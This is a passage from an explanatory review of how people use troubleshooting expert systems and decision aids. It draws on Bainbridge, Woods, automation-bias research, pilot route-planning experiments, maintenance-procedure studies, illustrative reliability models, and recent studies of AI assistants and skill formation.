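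In this case, an engaged staff member could ask the caller to describe the marks, and that would be enough, because the program's list suggests the question. But if the caller had loaded the wrong kind of paper and the program had no question about paper, the staff member would have to know that paper can cause such marks. So engagement can make up for a lack of knowledge when the program provides a clue, but it is less useful when the problem lies outside what the program covers.

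### How passive use could erode expertise

Technicians bring expertise to a session, but they also gain it by working on faults. The way they use a program may affect how much they learn.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She started from the claims that people can recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop the knowledge needed to work out a new strategy only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute because people understand little of it and soon forget it.

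An operator who only watches an automatic system gets no practice or feedback. Yet the employer expects that operator to take over when the system fails, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge noted that many people who monitored automated plants still relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and later generations of operators would not have those skills.

She applied the same reasoning to computers that give advice. A person following advice reacts more slowly than one who works out what to do alone, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lacked.

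A technician who spent ten years finding faults before a troubleshooting expert system arrived can compare its requests with that experience. Someone who has used the system since their first day may have carried out just as many tests without ever having to choose one. A study of the system's first users could therefore overestimate how well later users would catch its mistakes.

Woods asked how users of expert systems would develop or keep the expertise they need to filter the systems' answers. He pointed out that during development, the builders relied heavily on human experts to find and correct wrong answers. Once a system was in use, that job passed to its users.

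Explaining the program's reasoning might help users learn, but Woods had seen commercial reasons not to explain it. Some developers worried that a series of explanations would reveal enough of a program's rules for competitors to copy it. Others feared that users who became skilled at diagnosis would leave and compete with the company.

#### Argument and evidence

Both articles were mainly arguments, though Bainbridge cited studies for some of the steps. In several, experienced operators changed a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Other research showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. These findings show that skill matters and that attention lapses, but the studies did not follow operators over months or years to see whether they became worse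 at diagnosing faults. Bainbridge described the problem of later generations only as a matter of "some concern".

Woods presented the loss of skill as a question for research. His remarks about developers came from his own experience, but he did not say how common their attitude was.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that active learning builds skill. Idaszak and Hulin describe a 1985 study by John Carroll and colleagues of people learning to use a word processor. Those who explored the program and set their own goals recognised and recovered from errors faster than those who received traditional training based on procedures. They also needed less time to transfer what they had learned to a test. The study examined how people acquire a skill, so it does not show that passive use makes experienced people lose one.

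If Bainbridge and Woods were right, engagement and expertise reinforce each other. Technicians who know the equipment find it easier to question the program, and they learn more by doing so than passive technicians, who are then less able to question it the next time. A researcher who compared only technicians with equal knowledge could therefore underestimate the value of engagement, because the comparison would leave out whatever the active ones had learned from it earlier.

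But more involvement does not always improve results. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Idaszak and Hulin cited a 1987 experiment that suggested people may detect errors better when a process runs automatically than when they control it by hand.

Bainbridge suggested that operators of automatic systems practise by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, by using a simulator. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

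## Was passive use the technician's choice or the design's effect?

An employer can try to reduce passive use through training and practice if it comes from the technician, but needs a different program if it comes from the design. Roth and colleagues' comparison of passive and active technicians cannot separate the two causes, because the technicians worked with the same expert system. Some used it actively, so the design did not rule out active use. But it may have made active use harder for everyone, and only a comparison with another design could show by how much.

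### The role the program assigned

Woods, one of the study's three authors, attributed passive use mainly to the design. *Behind Human Error*, which cites the study on this point, argues that a program that controls the interaction also takes over effective authority for the diagnosis. Any reasoning the technician does about the fault has no effect on the session. For example, a technician who suspects a loose connector may have no way to tell the program.

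On this view, a passive technician who only supplies data does the job the program sets. An active technician does that job and, without help, a second one. Woods also thought that the designers of such programs assumed the user was incompetent, and that this assumption was almost always unwarranted.

### Three ways to be blamed

The program's authority would matter less if it also answered for the result. In practice the technician does, which creates the responsibility-authority double bind. *Behind Human Error* lists three ways in which people in this position can turn out to be wrong. In the invented mailroom, they would look like this:

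- The technician follows advice that proves wrong. They replace a working power supply, and the supervisor asks why they didn't check the safety switch.
- The technician rejects advice that proves right. They decide that the supply is sound and spend the morning on the wiring, but the supply was faulty after all.
- The technician rightly doubts the advice but fails to find the fault. They establish that the supply works and never reach the loose connector, so the supervisor finds a broken conveyor and a technician who ignored the program.

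The supervisor judges each case knowing how it ended, which the technician could not know at the time. The technician still has to answer for accepting or rejecting the program's output, even if it is called "only advice."

Blame could push a technician towards passive use, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that when a technician doubts the program's answer, the answer is wrong 70 times in 100. A technician who follows these answers fails 70 times. One who rejects them all fails in the 30 cases where the program was right. If they can find the fault unaided in half of the other 70, they fail in another 35, for a total of 65. Rejecting the doubtful answers is therefore slightly better for the repair shop. But if the employer treats a failure as twice as serious when the technician has departed from the program, those 65 failures count as 130, compared with 70 for following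 the answers, and the technician has a good reason to follow advice they believe is wrong.

Woods predicted in 1985 that the double bind would push users to one of two extremes. Some would always reject the program's answers, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences of doing so wrongly would be too serious for them. He cited earlier reports of the same bind among people using simpler decision aids and among operators of an automated steel mill.

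People who consult a human specialist usually avoid this problem because they tend to hand over responsibility along with authority. In 1991, Charles Billings, who studied automation in aircraft, made it a design principle that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority.

*Behind Human Error* describes the evidence on separating the technician's choice from the design's effect as limited but consistent. It cites two studies, Roth and colleagues' study and Hirschhorn's study of the nuclear power plant whose managers required staff to follow written procedures to the letter.

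### How staff at the nuclear plant worked around their instructions

The plant's staff were at fault if they departed from a procedure, even an inadequate one, and also if they followed an inadequate procedure and the job went badly. As licensed professionals, they could receive personal fines for errors. They could wait for formal permission to depart from a procedure, but waiting every time would have slowed the work substantially. They could also ask managers to change the procedure, but the process was long and cumbersome. *Behind Human Error* calls this unsurprising, because easy changes might have seemed to undermine the policy of strict compliance.

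The staff responded with what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system". One worker described it as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

People can therefore remain active under an arrangement that demands passive use. These workers kept using their judgement but hid it, so an outside observer could have thought they were passive. A technician could do the same with a troubleshooting program. Suppose the technician in the mailroom is sure that the power supply works and enters "24" without taking the measurement. The program moves on to the relay, and the technician soon finds the loose connector. The session looks like obedient use of a program that worked well, but its record contains a reading nobody took, and the builders never learn that the test needs a warning about the safety switch.

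Hirschhorn studied one plant, where the pressure came from a management policy, not a computer. The comparison with an expert system is closest when an employer requires technicians to use the program and later checks whether they followed its instructions.

### Complacency and automation bias

Other researchers focus on the user's attention. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. Complacency is checking an automatic system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures. Automation bias is giving a decision aid's output too much weight. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them (an error of omission). The passive technician in the mailroom made an error of commission by replacing the supply. The technician's failure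 to examine the connector, which the program did not mention, resembles an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A technician with three other machines waiting saves time by trusting a program that is usually right, and a long run of correct answers makes checking seem less worthwhile. A general dislike of mental effort may also contribute to complacency. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

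This account attributes passive use more to the person, but it does not treat it as a free choice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Instructions did help Idaszak and Hulin's students, but those students had no adviser to mislead them. Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed both problems to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. They could therefore agree with Woods that design matters but disagree about where to look first for the cause.

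### An experiment with three versions of one program

Philip Smith, an engineer at Ohio State University, and his colleagues argued in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) that labels such as "overreliance" are shallow explanations of poor decisions. If a pilot accepts a bad route from a computer, "overreliance" describes the mistake but doesn't explain how it happened. A designer needs to know what the pilot looked at, what they failed to consider and how the program contributed to both.

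Layton and colleagues tested this by changing the program and keeping the task the same. They gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route during a flight, for example to avoid a storm. It came in three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a weather map, and the program worked out details such as the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain or snow and ask the program for the shortest route within them.
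- The automatic version had all these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

The researchers randomly assigned 10 pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more expert or more engaged pilots all ended up with one version. The researchers also found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance.

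Each pilot had about an hour and a half of training and then worked through the same four cases. The first and third cases show most clearly how the program's suggestions affected the pilots. The table gives the number of pilots out of 10 in each group.

| What the pilots did | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
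| First case: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third case: chose the program's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The sketching version did not suggest routes, so its figures for "the program's route" count pilots who arrived at the same route on their own.

#### How the design changed what pilots considered

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route. All 30 pilots went round the north of it, but most of the sketching group left a wider margin. The difference between the groups' routes was statistically significant, and the pilots' comments as they worked help to explain it.

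A pilot who sketched a route had to build it one leg at a time, and at one point had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. To choose, the pilot had to look at a detailed map, which showed that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. Pilots then asked what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Almost all the pilots in the other two groups looked at the program's finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine.

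The program's route was reasonable in this case, so the pilots who accepted it made no mistake. But they had skipped the step that led other pilots to consider whether the forecast might be wrong. Layton and colleagues had not predicted this effect in the first case, and remarked that they too had not thought enough about uncertainty in the weather.

#### The case with weak advice

In the third case, thunderstorms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the forecast as certain. If the pilot allowed no turbulence or precipitation, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route was safer, although it included some turbulence. The automatic version displayed the eastern route at the start, while pilots with the on-request version saw it only if they set those limits.

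Four of the 10 pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with 3 in the on-request group and 1 in the sketching group. But 9 of the 10 pilots in the automatic group also worked out at least one other kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not simply accepted what they saw.

Several of them compared the routes poorly. They drew a western route, or asked the program for one, and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then went back to the eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots were active in that they explored alternatives, but they examined their own alternative more critically than the program's suggestion, which they kept by default.

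Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for the difference between 1, 3 and 4 pilots in this case. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the comparison between the sketching and automatic groups, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The large difference in the first case and the pilots' comments on how they reached their decisions are stronger evidence that the design had an effect.

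Removing the suggestions would not have solved the problem either. In the second case, 4 of the 10 sketching pilots took a southern detour that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than the northern route. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map and so missed the headwinds to the south. The program's suggestion led nearly all the pilots who received it north. Even in the third case, the sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route had worked it out himself, one leg at a time. Another sketching pilot flew east around the whole storm, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues concluded that keeping people involved does not guarantee a good decision.

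#### What the experiment says about the technicians

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) later reported on the 30 pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. An early suggestion from the program affected how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Designers often keep a person "in the loop" as a safeguard against a program's mistakes, but this result suggests that the program can weaken that safeguard.

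The experiment supports Woods's view that design affects how people use a program, even when the users are experts. The pilots' situation differed from the technicians', though, because all three versions let pilots draw their own routes and look at whatever weather information they wanted, unlike a program with machine control. If a suggestion can influence people with this much freedom, a program that also controls the investigation might influence its users more, but the experiment did not test that.

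It also doesn't test much of the complacency account. The pilots used the program for a single session, so they hadn't seen it give correct answers for months. They had only one task, and nobody would blame them if an imaginary flight went badly. A technician in a busy repair shop has seen months of correct answers, has other work to attend to, and can be blamed for a bad repair. The design and the user's attention could both contribute to passive use there, and each could strengthen the other's effect.

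### Designs that allow active use

The active technicians in the invented sessions had to work out which fact had caused the program's error and then start a new session to correct it. The program did not help with either step, but a builder could make both easier.

#### Visible reasoning

A program could display the facts behind its current conclusion. In the mailroom, the screen might show that the power supply is the suspected fault because the conveyor is plugged in, the fuse is intact and the output is zero. A technician who remembers the lit lamp could then see which fact to question.

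The timing of the explanation also matters. Woods's hypothetical consultant gave its explanation only after its solution. The sketching pilots noticed the risk from the storm because they saw it on the map while choosing the next leg. Likewise, a technician would benefit more from seeing the program's reasons before replacing the supply than after the new one has failed.

Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed a similar arrangement, in which an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person decides how to respond. They found that the machine's output is more useful as evidence for the person to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. To weigh evidence properly, a technician has to know where it came from. If the program's diagnosis rests on the technician's own zero reading, treating it as independent confirmation of that reading would count the same measurement twice.

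Some programs show a likelihood beside each possible fault, which can give a false impression of openness. Woods pointed out that the methods behind such figures often support only a ranking, although the display presents them as measurements. A technician who sees 0.8 beside the power supply and 0.4 beside the connector may think the supply is twice as likely to be at fault, when the method justifies only ranking it first.

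#### A way to correct earlier answers

A program that replaces an answer in its list of facts must also recheck the conclusions it drew from the old answer, so it needs a record of which conclusions depend on which facts. Computer scientists call this record-keeping truth maintenance.

Suppose the passive technician in the mailroom discovers the safety switch after testing for a short circuit. By then, the program has concluded that the first supply was faulty, that something is shorting the new one, and that the conveyor should go to the workshop. All three conclusions depend on readings of zero taken with the power off. When the technician marks those readings as wrong, the program should withdraw the conclusions, keep the answers about the plug and the fuse, and prompt for the output again.

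Without such a record, the technician has to start again and repeat every answer. This takes little effort in a short session but more after 40 tests, when a technician with a slight doubt may decide to carry on. Even with the record, the technician has to suspect the right fact, so it makes recovery easier but does little to help anyone notice the problem.

#### Shared control

Alty and Coombs's studies of university computer advisers, published in 1980, are Woods's main evidence that an adviser should share control. In the better sessions, the two people shared control. The person seeking help was an experienced computer user with their own task, and the adviser was an expert on the local computer system. Each had to look beyond their own field to understand what the other knew. The studies are therefore a good model for a technician who knows a particular machine and a program that stores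 general rules about its type. But shared control may not fully explain why these sessions went better, since experienced users probably asked better questions and could make more use of the answers.

One way to share control is to have the person propose a plan and the program criticise it, the reverse of the usual order. Woods cited several such projects, including ATTENDING (1983), which commented on a physician's plan for managing a patient. In the mailroom, the technician might enter a plan to replace the power supply. The program could reply that the lamp uses the same supply and ask whether it has been lit. The technician would have formed a view of the fault before seeing the program's, so the program would be less likely to narrow the search at the start. But the program could mention the lamp only if its builders had recorded the shared supply, and a technician with no idea where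 to begin would have no plan to enter.

Layton and colleagues suggested a less demanding change, in which the program would offer the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would then have to look at the weather data to choose between them. The researchers warned that people might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them was poor.

More recent work has also looked at when a program should give its recommendation. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang argues that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the person's decision process. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of 32 professional pilots that compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots as they work towards a decision. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they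 also had recommendations. However, continuous support could be disrupted, so adding recommendations to it still requires care.

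## When is following the program enough?

The failures of passive use described so far begin when the program goes off track. As long as its instructions lead towards the fault, a person can find the fault by simply following them, and stopping to question them may waste time or introduce a mistake. Research on step-by-step maintenance instructions, much of it for the US armed forces, found that people with very little training could do well by following them.

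### High-school students and Air Force technicians

In a study by Elliott (1967), twenty high-school students with no background in electronics had 12 hours of training and then had to find and repair faults on a realistic equipment simulator. They used guides in which the result of each check determined where to check next. Like DELTA, the guides specified the tests, and the students carried them out.

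According to the summary in *Impact of Advanced Maintenance Data and Task Oriented Training Technologies* (Foley, 1978), students with a high aptitude for electronics found 93 per cent of the faults, and those with a medium aptitude found 83 per cent. Experienced Air Force technicians using ordinary manuals found 84.2 per cent. The comparison became known through a 1971 study by Elliott and Joyce, which later reviewers cite as showing that the students did as well as or better than the technicians.

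The two groups differed in their instructions as well as their experience. The result shows that good instructions can make up for a lack of experience, at least on a simulator. It does not show how the technicians would have done with the same guides, or whether they would have exceeded 93 per cent by using the guides actively.

The guides' quality came partly from how their builders chose the tests. Elliott's *Development of Fully Proceduralized Troubleshooting Routines* described a method that picks the test giving the most information per unit of cost. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of eight components connected in a row. Testing at the midpoint halves the number of components that could be faulty, which gives one bit of information. Testing only the first component gives about 0.54 bits, because that component probably works. But suppose cost is measured in time, and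 the midpoint test takes four minutes while the other takes one. The midpoint test then gives 0.25 bits a minute and the other gives 0.54, so the guide should start with the first component. The guide let students follow this order without doing the calculation, which few could manage at the bench.

A later Air Force study by Potter and Thomas (1976) gave technicians different kinds of instructions for an aircraft's radar and its computer. According to Foley, technicians with up to six months' experience found about 89 per cent of the faults when they used fully step-by-step instructions. With a less detailed decision tree, they found 78 per cent of the faults they looked for on the aircraft and 61 per cent of those in the repair shop. The decision tree for the shop lacked pictures showing where to find each part, which may explain some of the larger gap there. On the aircraft, experienced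 technicians did quite well with any of the instructions, including ordinary manuals.

### Conditions in which strict following worked

The clearest successes came from tasks that did not involve finding a fault, such as removing and replacing parts. In an Air Force project that ended in 1969, apprentices with about five months' exposure to the aircraft and people from unrelated jobs completed the tasks without error using step-by-step instructions. Experienced specialists made errors with traditional manuals but none with these instructions.

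For a task like this, the writer of the instructions can know every action in advance. The researchers had also checked all the trial's instructions on the real equipment. Foley considered such checking essential, preferably with people like the intended users, because even a careful analysis of a task on paper left out things users needed to know. In a smaller Navy trial, inexperienced staff could not use the instructions effectively until someone had checked them this way.

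Ockerman and Pritchett (2000), in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, write that if people are to follow a procedure exactly, it must cover the situations that arise, specify each action in enough detail, and produce the intended result. They thought strictly following such a procedure suited workers who were unfamiliar with the task. Workers who know the task can use a less complete procedure as a guide.

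Their review includes cases where following the instructions was enough and cases where it was not. In a study of military jet repair, inspectors did better with instructions on a wearable computer because they followed them more closely, and the instructions were thorough and suited to the situation. In Ockerman and Pritchett's own study, pilots inspected a light aircraft before a flight. The checklist was deliberately brief, and pilots were supposed to look for other problems too. Those who used it on a wearable computer made few, if any, checks beyond those on the list, and 9 of the 10 said they had inspected the aircraft differently from usual. The study was too small for firm statistical conclusions, but it suggests that people can treat a guideline as a complete set of instructions when a computer presents it one step at a time.

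Following instructions strictly can also keep causing failures long after the equipment has changed. Ockerman and Pritchett describe a Titan rocket launch that failed in 1999 because a thermal wrapping stopped a connector between two stages from separating properly. Staff had apparently applied the wrapping as instructed, but the instructions were 21 years old and relied on a drawing that omitted the requirements for separation.

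#### Why the Navy had a different experience

*The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, a 1989 US Army review, contrasts the students' success with Nauta's 1985 study of Navy maintenance. Navy technicians had procedural training, manuals and automatic test equipment, but these left them unprepared for many of the faults they met. They replaced parts until the problem disappeared and called in contractors and special teams. They also lacked the basic knowledge to learn from experience.

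The built-in tests in the Navy's equipment were supposed to identify a set share of the faults, but they fell short. The manuals did not explain how to find those faults because their writers had assumed the tests would catch them. The training also left out general troubleshooting because it covered only expected tasks. A technician who followed every instruction correctly could therefore run out of instructions before finding the fault.

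The review reconciles the two findings by noting that step-by-step aids help novices when the aids are available and accurate. But service manuals often arrived late, contained errors and lagged behind changes to the equipment. The review also warns that many troubleshooting experiments had students find faults in a network diagram, and seldom allowed for errors in the instructions. Such experiments measure how well people follow correct instructions, which is only part of what an employer needs to know.

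### A simple model of passive and active use

The choice between passive and active use depends on how often the program stays on track and what the user does when they question it. The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. It uses three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that the program stays on track.
- *r* is the chance that an active user recovers and finds the fault when the program goes off track.
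- *f* is the chance that an active user spoils a correct diagnosis, for example by rejecting it and repairing the wrong part.

A passive user succeeds only when the program stays on track, so their chance of success is *p*, the probability that it does. An active user succeeds if the program stays on track and they do not spoil its diagnosis, or if it goes off track and they recover. Their chance of success is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *f* is the probability that they spoil the diagnosis when the program is on track, and *r* is the probability that they recover when it is not.

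Active use does better when the user rescues more sessions than they spoil, that is, when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pf*. If *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05, this holds when *p* is below about 0.91.

| Chance that the program stays on track | Passive success | Active success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.941 |

Active use helps a great deal when the program is unreliable. At an accuracy of 0.90 it makes almost no difference, and at 0.98 it makes results worse, because for every 2 wrong diagnoses the user could correct, there are 98 correct ones the user could wrongly change. Active and passive use do equally well when *p* equals *r*/(*r* + *f*), which is about 0.91 here.

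The break-even point depends on the user's skill. An expert who recovers from 80 per cent of the program's wrong diagnoses and spoils only 1 per cent of its correct ones does better with active use until the program is about 99 per cent reliable. For a novice who recovers from 10 per cent and spoils 10 per cent, the break-even point is 50 per cent reliability. So the high-school students were probably right to follow their guides, though an expert might have been right to question the same guides.

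Teaching theory is not enough to raise *r*. *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding* cites a 1985 review by Morris and Rouse in which several studies found that theoretical information did not improve troubleshooting, even though technicians often wanted more of it. Novices needed to learn how to use the information, such as by relating a diagram to the actual equipment or planning how to find the fault. To recover, technicians must also depart from the instructions safely and effectively, which the nuclear plant operators did not always manage.

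#### Real values and backup experts

*Behind Human Error* does not say how often the program in Roth and colleagues' study went off track, so we cannot use the model to work out how much active use should have helped in that study. Foley estimated that newly trained staff could find 90 to 95 per cent of faults by following high-quality instructions. With the *r* and *f* in the table, active use would be very slightly better than following instructions that succeed 90 per cent of the time. If the instructions succeed 95 per cent of the time, active use would do worse, at 92.75 per cent. Foley's estimate may be too high, because his laboratory had developed such instructions and he was arguing for their wider use.

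He recommended a separate group of backup experts for the remaining 5 to 10 per cent of cases. In the model, this means the novice follows the instructions and an expert takes over only if they fail, so the expert cannot overturn a correct diagnosis. If the instructions work in 95 per cent of cases and the expert solves half of the rest, together they solve 97.5 per cent.

Technicians can follow the program and call an expert only after a repair fails, but only if the failure is obvious and does little damage. If a conveyor still won't start, the technician knows the repair has failed and has lost only a part and some time. But if the program wrongly reports that an aircraft component is sound, the first sign of the mistake may come in flight, when it is too late to call an expert.

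#### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the time that questioning takes. Suppose questioning the program adds 10 minutes to every session and the program goes off track in 2 of 100 sessions. If *r* is 0.5, the technician spends 1,000 minutes on questions to rescue one session.

The comparison also treats every failure as equally serious. Suppose that failing to notice an off-track program does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct diagnosis, because it leaves a dangerous fault in place. Count each spoiled diagnosis as 1 unit of harm and each missed error as 10. At 98 per cent reliability, 100 passive sessions include 2 missed errors, for a total of 20 units. The same number of active sessions includes 1 missed error and 4.9 spoiled diagnoses, for a total of 14.9. Active use is then the better choice, even though it finds fewer faults.

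If Bainbridge was right that people lose diagnostic knowledge they do not use, years of passive use will reduce *r*. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the break-even point from 91 per cent to 80 per cent. An employer who compared the two strategies at that stage might conclude that following the program was best, but this would be partly because requiring technicians to follow it had weakened their diagnostic skills.

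The program's reliability also depends on the user, since a misread meter can lead it to a wrong diagnosis. A technician who checks their own readings raises *p* without overriding any diagnosis, so some active habits carry little risk of replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### Deciding when to doubt the program

In the model, *r* and *f* are separate, but both depend on how readily the technician doubts the program. A technician who questions everything will catch most of its mistakes but also reject many correct diagnoses.

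Signal detection theory, which Woods used to describe how people filter a program's answers, can quantify this trade-off. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) explain in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that researchers can apply it to a person, a machine or the two together. Here the "signal" is a program that has gone off track. Technicians see signs of trouble even in good sessions, but the signs are stronger on average when the program is wrong. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between these two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much the signs vary from one session to another. The response criterion is how strong the signs must be before the technician starts to doubt the program.

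Suppose two technicians both have a *d′* of 1.5, and the signs are normally distributed, as the standard theory assumes. The suspicious technician sets the criterion half a standard deviation above the average for a good session, and so doubts the program in 84 per cent of off-track sessions but also in 31 per cent of good ones. The trusting technician sets it two standard deviations above the average, and doubts the program in 31 per cent of off-track sessions and 2 per cent of good ones. When either doubts the program, they discard its answer and work unaided, finding the fault half the time. The table shows how many faults each finds in 100 sessions.

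| Sessions in which the program stays on track | Always follow | Suspicious technician | Trusting technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 63 | 57 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 91 |
| 98 | 98 | 84 | 97 |

The technicians are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the better strategy depends on the program. With the 90 per cent program, the suspicious technician and program together do worse than the program alone, because the technician catches few mistakes and discards many correct answers. The same could easily happen to someone who moved from an old, unreliable program to a new one and stayed just as suspicious.

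If sensitivity is zero, the technician is as likely to doubt a right answer as a wrong one. Under the same assumptions, overriding the program helps only if the program is wrong more than half the time. A technician who knows nothing about the equipment beyond what the program displays may have a sensitivity close to zero.

Woods cited an analysis by Robinson and Sorkin (1985) to support his warning that a person and machine together might do worse than the machine alone. The analysis treated the two as decision makers in series. Woods also reported that, in this kind of analysis, the machine's evidence quickly loses value to the person if the machine is biased for or against certain events, even if it is a sensitive detector by itself. For example, if a program names the power supply as the fault on even the slightest evidence, the technician has little reason to believe that diagnosis.

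#### Adjusting the machine to the person

Designers usually set a machine's threshold for an automatic alert to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) shows that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and machine together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the person monitors the process and how much other work they have.

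An operator with limited time to check alerts can find more faults when the machine is less sensitive. In an invented example, a machine at a sensitive setting detects 9 of 10 faults in a shift but also raises 90 false alarms. The operator has time to check only 30 of the 99 alerts and, choosing at random, will find about 3 faults. At a less sensitive setting, the machine detects only 7 faults but raises just 14 false alarms, so the operator can check all 21 alerts and find all 7 detected faults.

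Unlike an alarm, a troubleshooting program conducts a whole investigation, so these results apply to it only by analogy. They still suggest that a builder could improve how well the technician and program perform together by changing when the program gives a diagnosis. If technicians rarely have time to question its answers, the program might require another test before it identifies a fault in a part that is expensive to replace.

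People do not always choose a sensible criterion on their own. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment that compared aided performance with several models of how people could combine their own judgement with a machine's. It notes that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency describes the opposite mistake of checking too little. Telling users to question the program more would help those who are complacent, but it would harm the performance of those who already reject too much good advice.

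## Do users of today's AI advisors divide in the same way?

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT divide in a similar way. Some hand over the task and accept the answer, while others ask questions and do more of the reasoning themselves. However, most of the evidence comes from observing how people choose to work, as in the 1987 study. Trials with stronger designs usually vary the advice, or access to it, and let people use it as they like. Some also measure what people learned, whereas the technicians' success depended on finding a fault.

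### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to all of them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, also got an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The assistant could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

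The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors, which are closest to a technician's work. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think this practice helps explain the difference in scores, which is close to Bainbridge's argument that people develop diagnostic knowledge only by using it.

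Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to the assistant reduced learning, at least over an hour. But the researchers assigned only access, and participants who had the assistant chose how to use it. The researchers later used screen recordings to sort 24 of these participants into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | Programmers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
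|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The programmers who repeatedly asked for fixes and checks made between 5 and 15 requests each, yet had the lowest scores. They were active if measured by number of requests, but they were asking the assistant to solve the problem, whereas the high scorers were trying to understand it. The two programmers with the highest average score worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they asked about the code afterwards.

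Two people are far too few to support a figure of 86 per cent, and none of the groups is large. As with the 1987 contrast, prior knowledge could also explain the patterns, since programmers who already knew more may have asked better questions and would have done better in the quiz anyway. Because the assistant could complete both tasks, the study did not test whether people notice bad advice. Delegation did get the work finished, as everyone with the assistant completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

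*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. People with easier access to the help asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the last stage. How much people delegate therefore depends partly on how easy the designer makes it. But people chose whether to ask, so the lower scores may partly reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

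In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that a programmer who uses AI instead of practising can submit the same work as one who uses it to support practice. They differ in the skill they have acquired, which contests that ban AI may reveal. Passive and active technicians are similarly hard to tell apart until the program goes off track.

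Knowledge workers in a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin caution that observational surveys like this one may not capture what the AI itself caused.

### Consultants who kept control of the analysis

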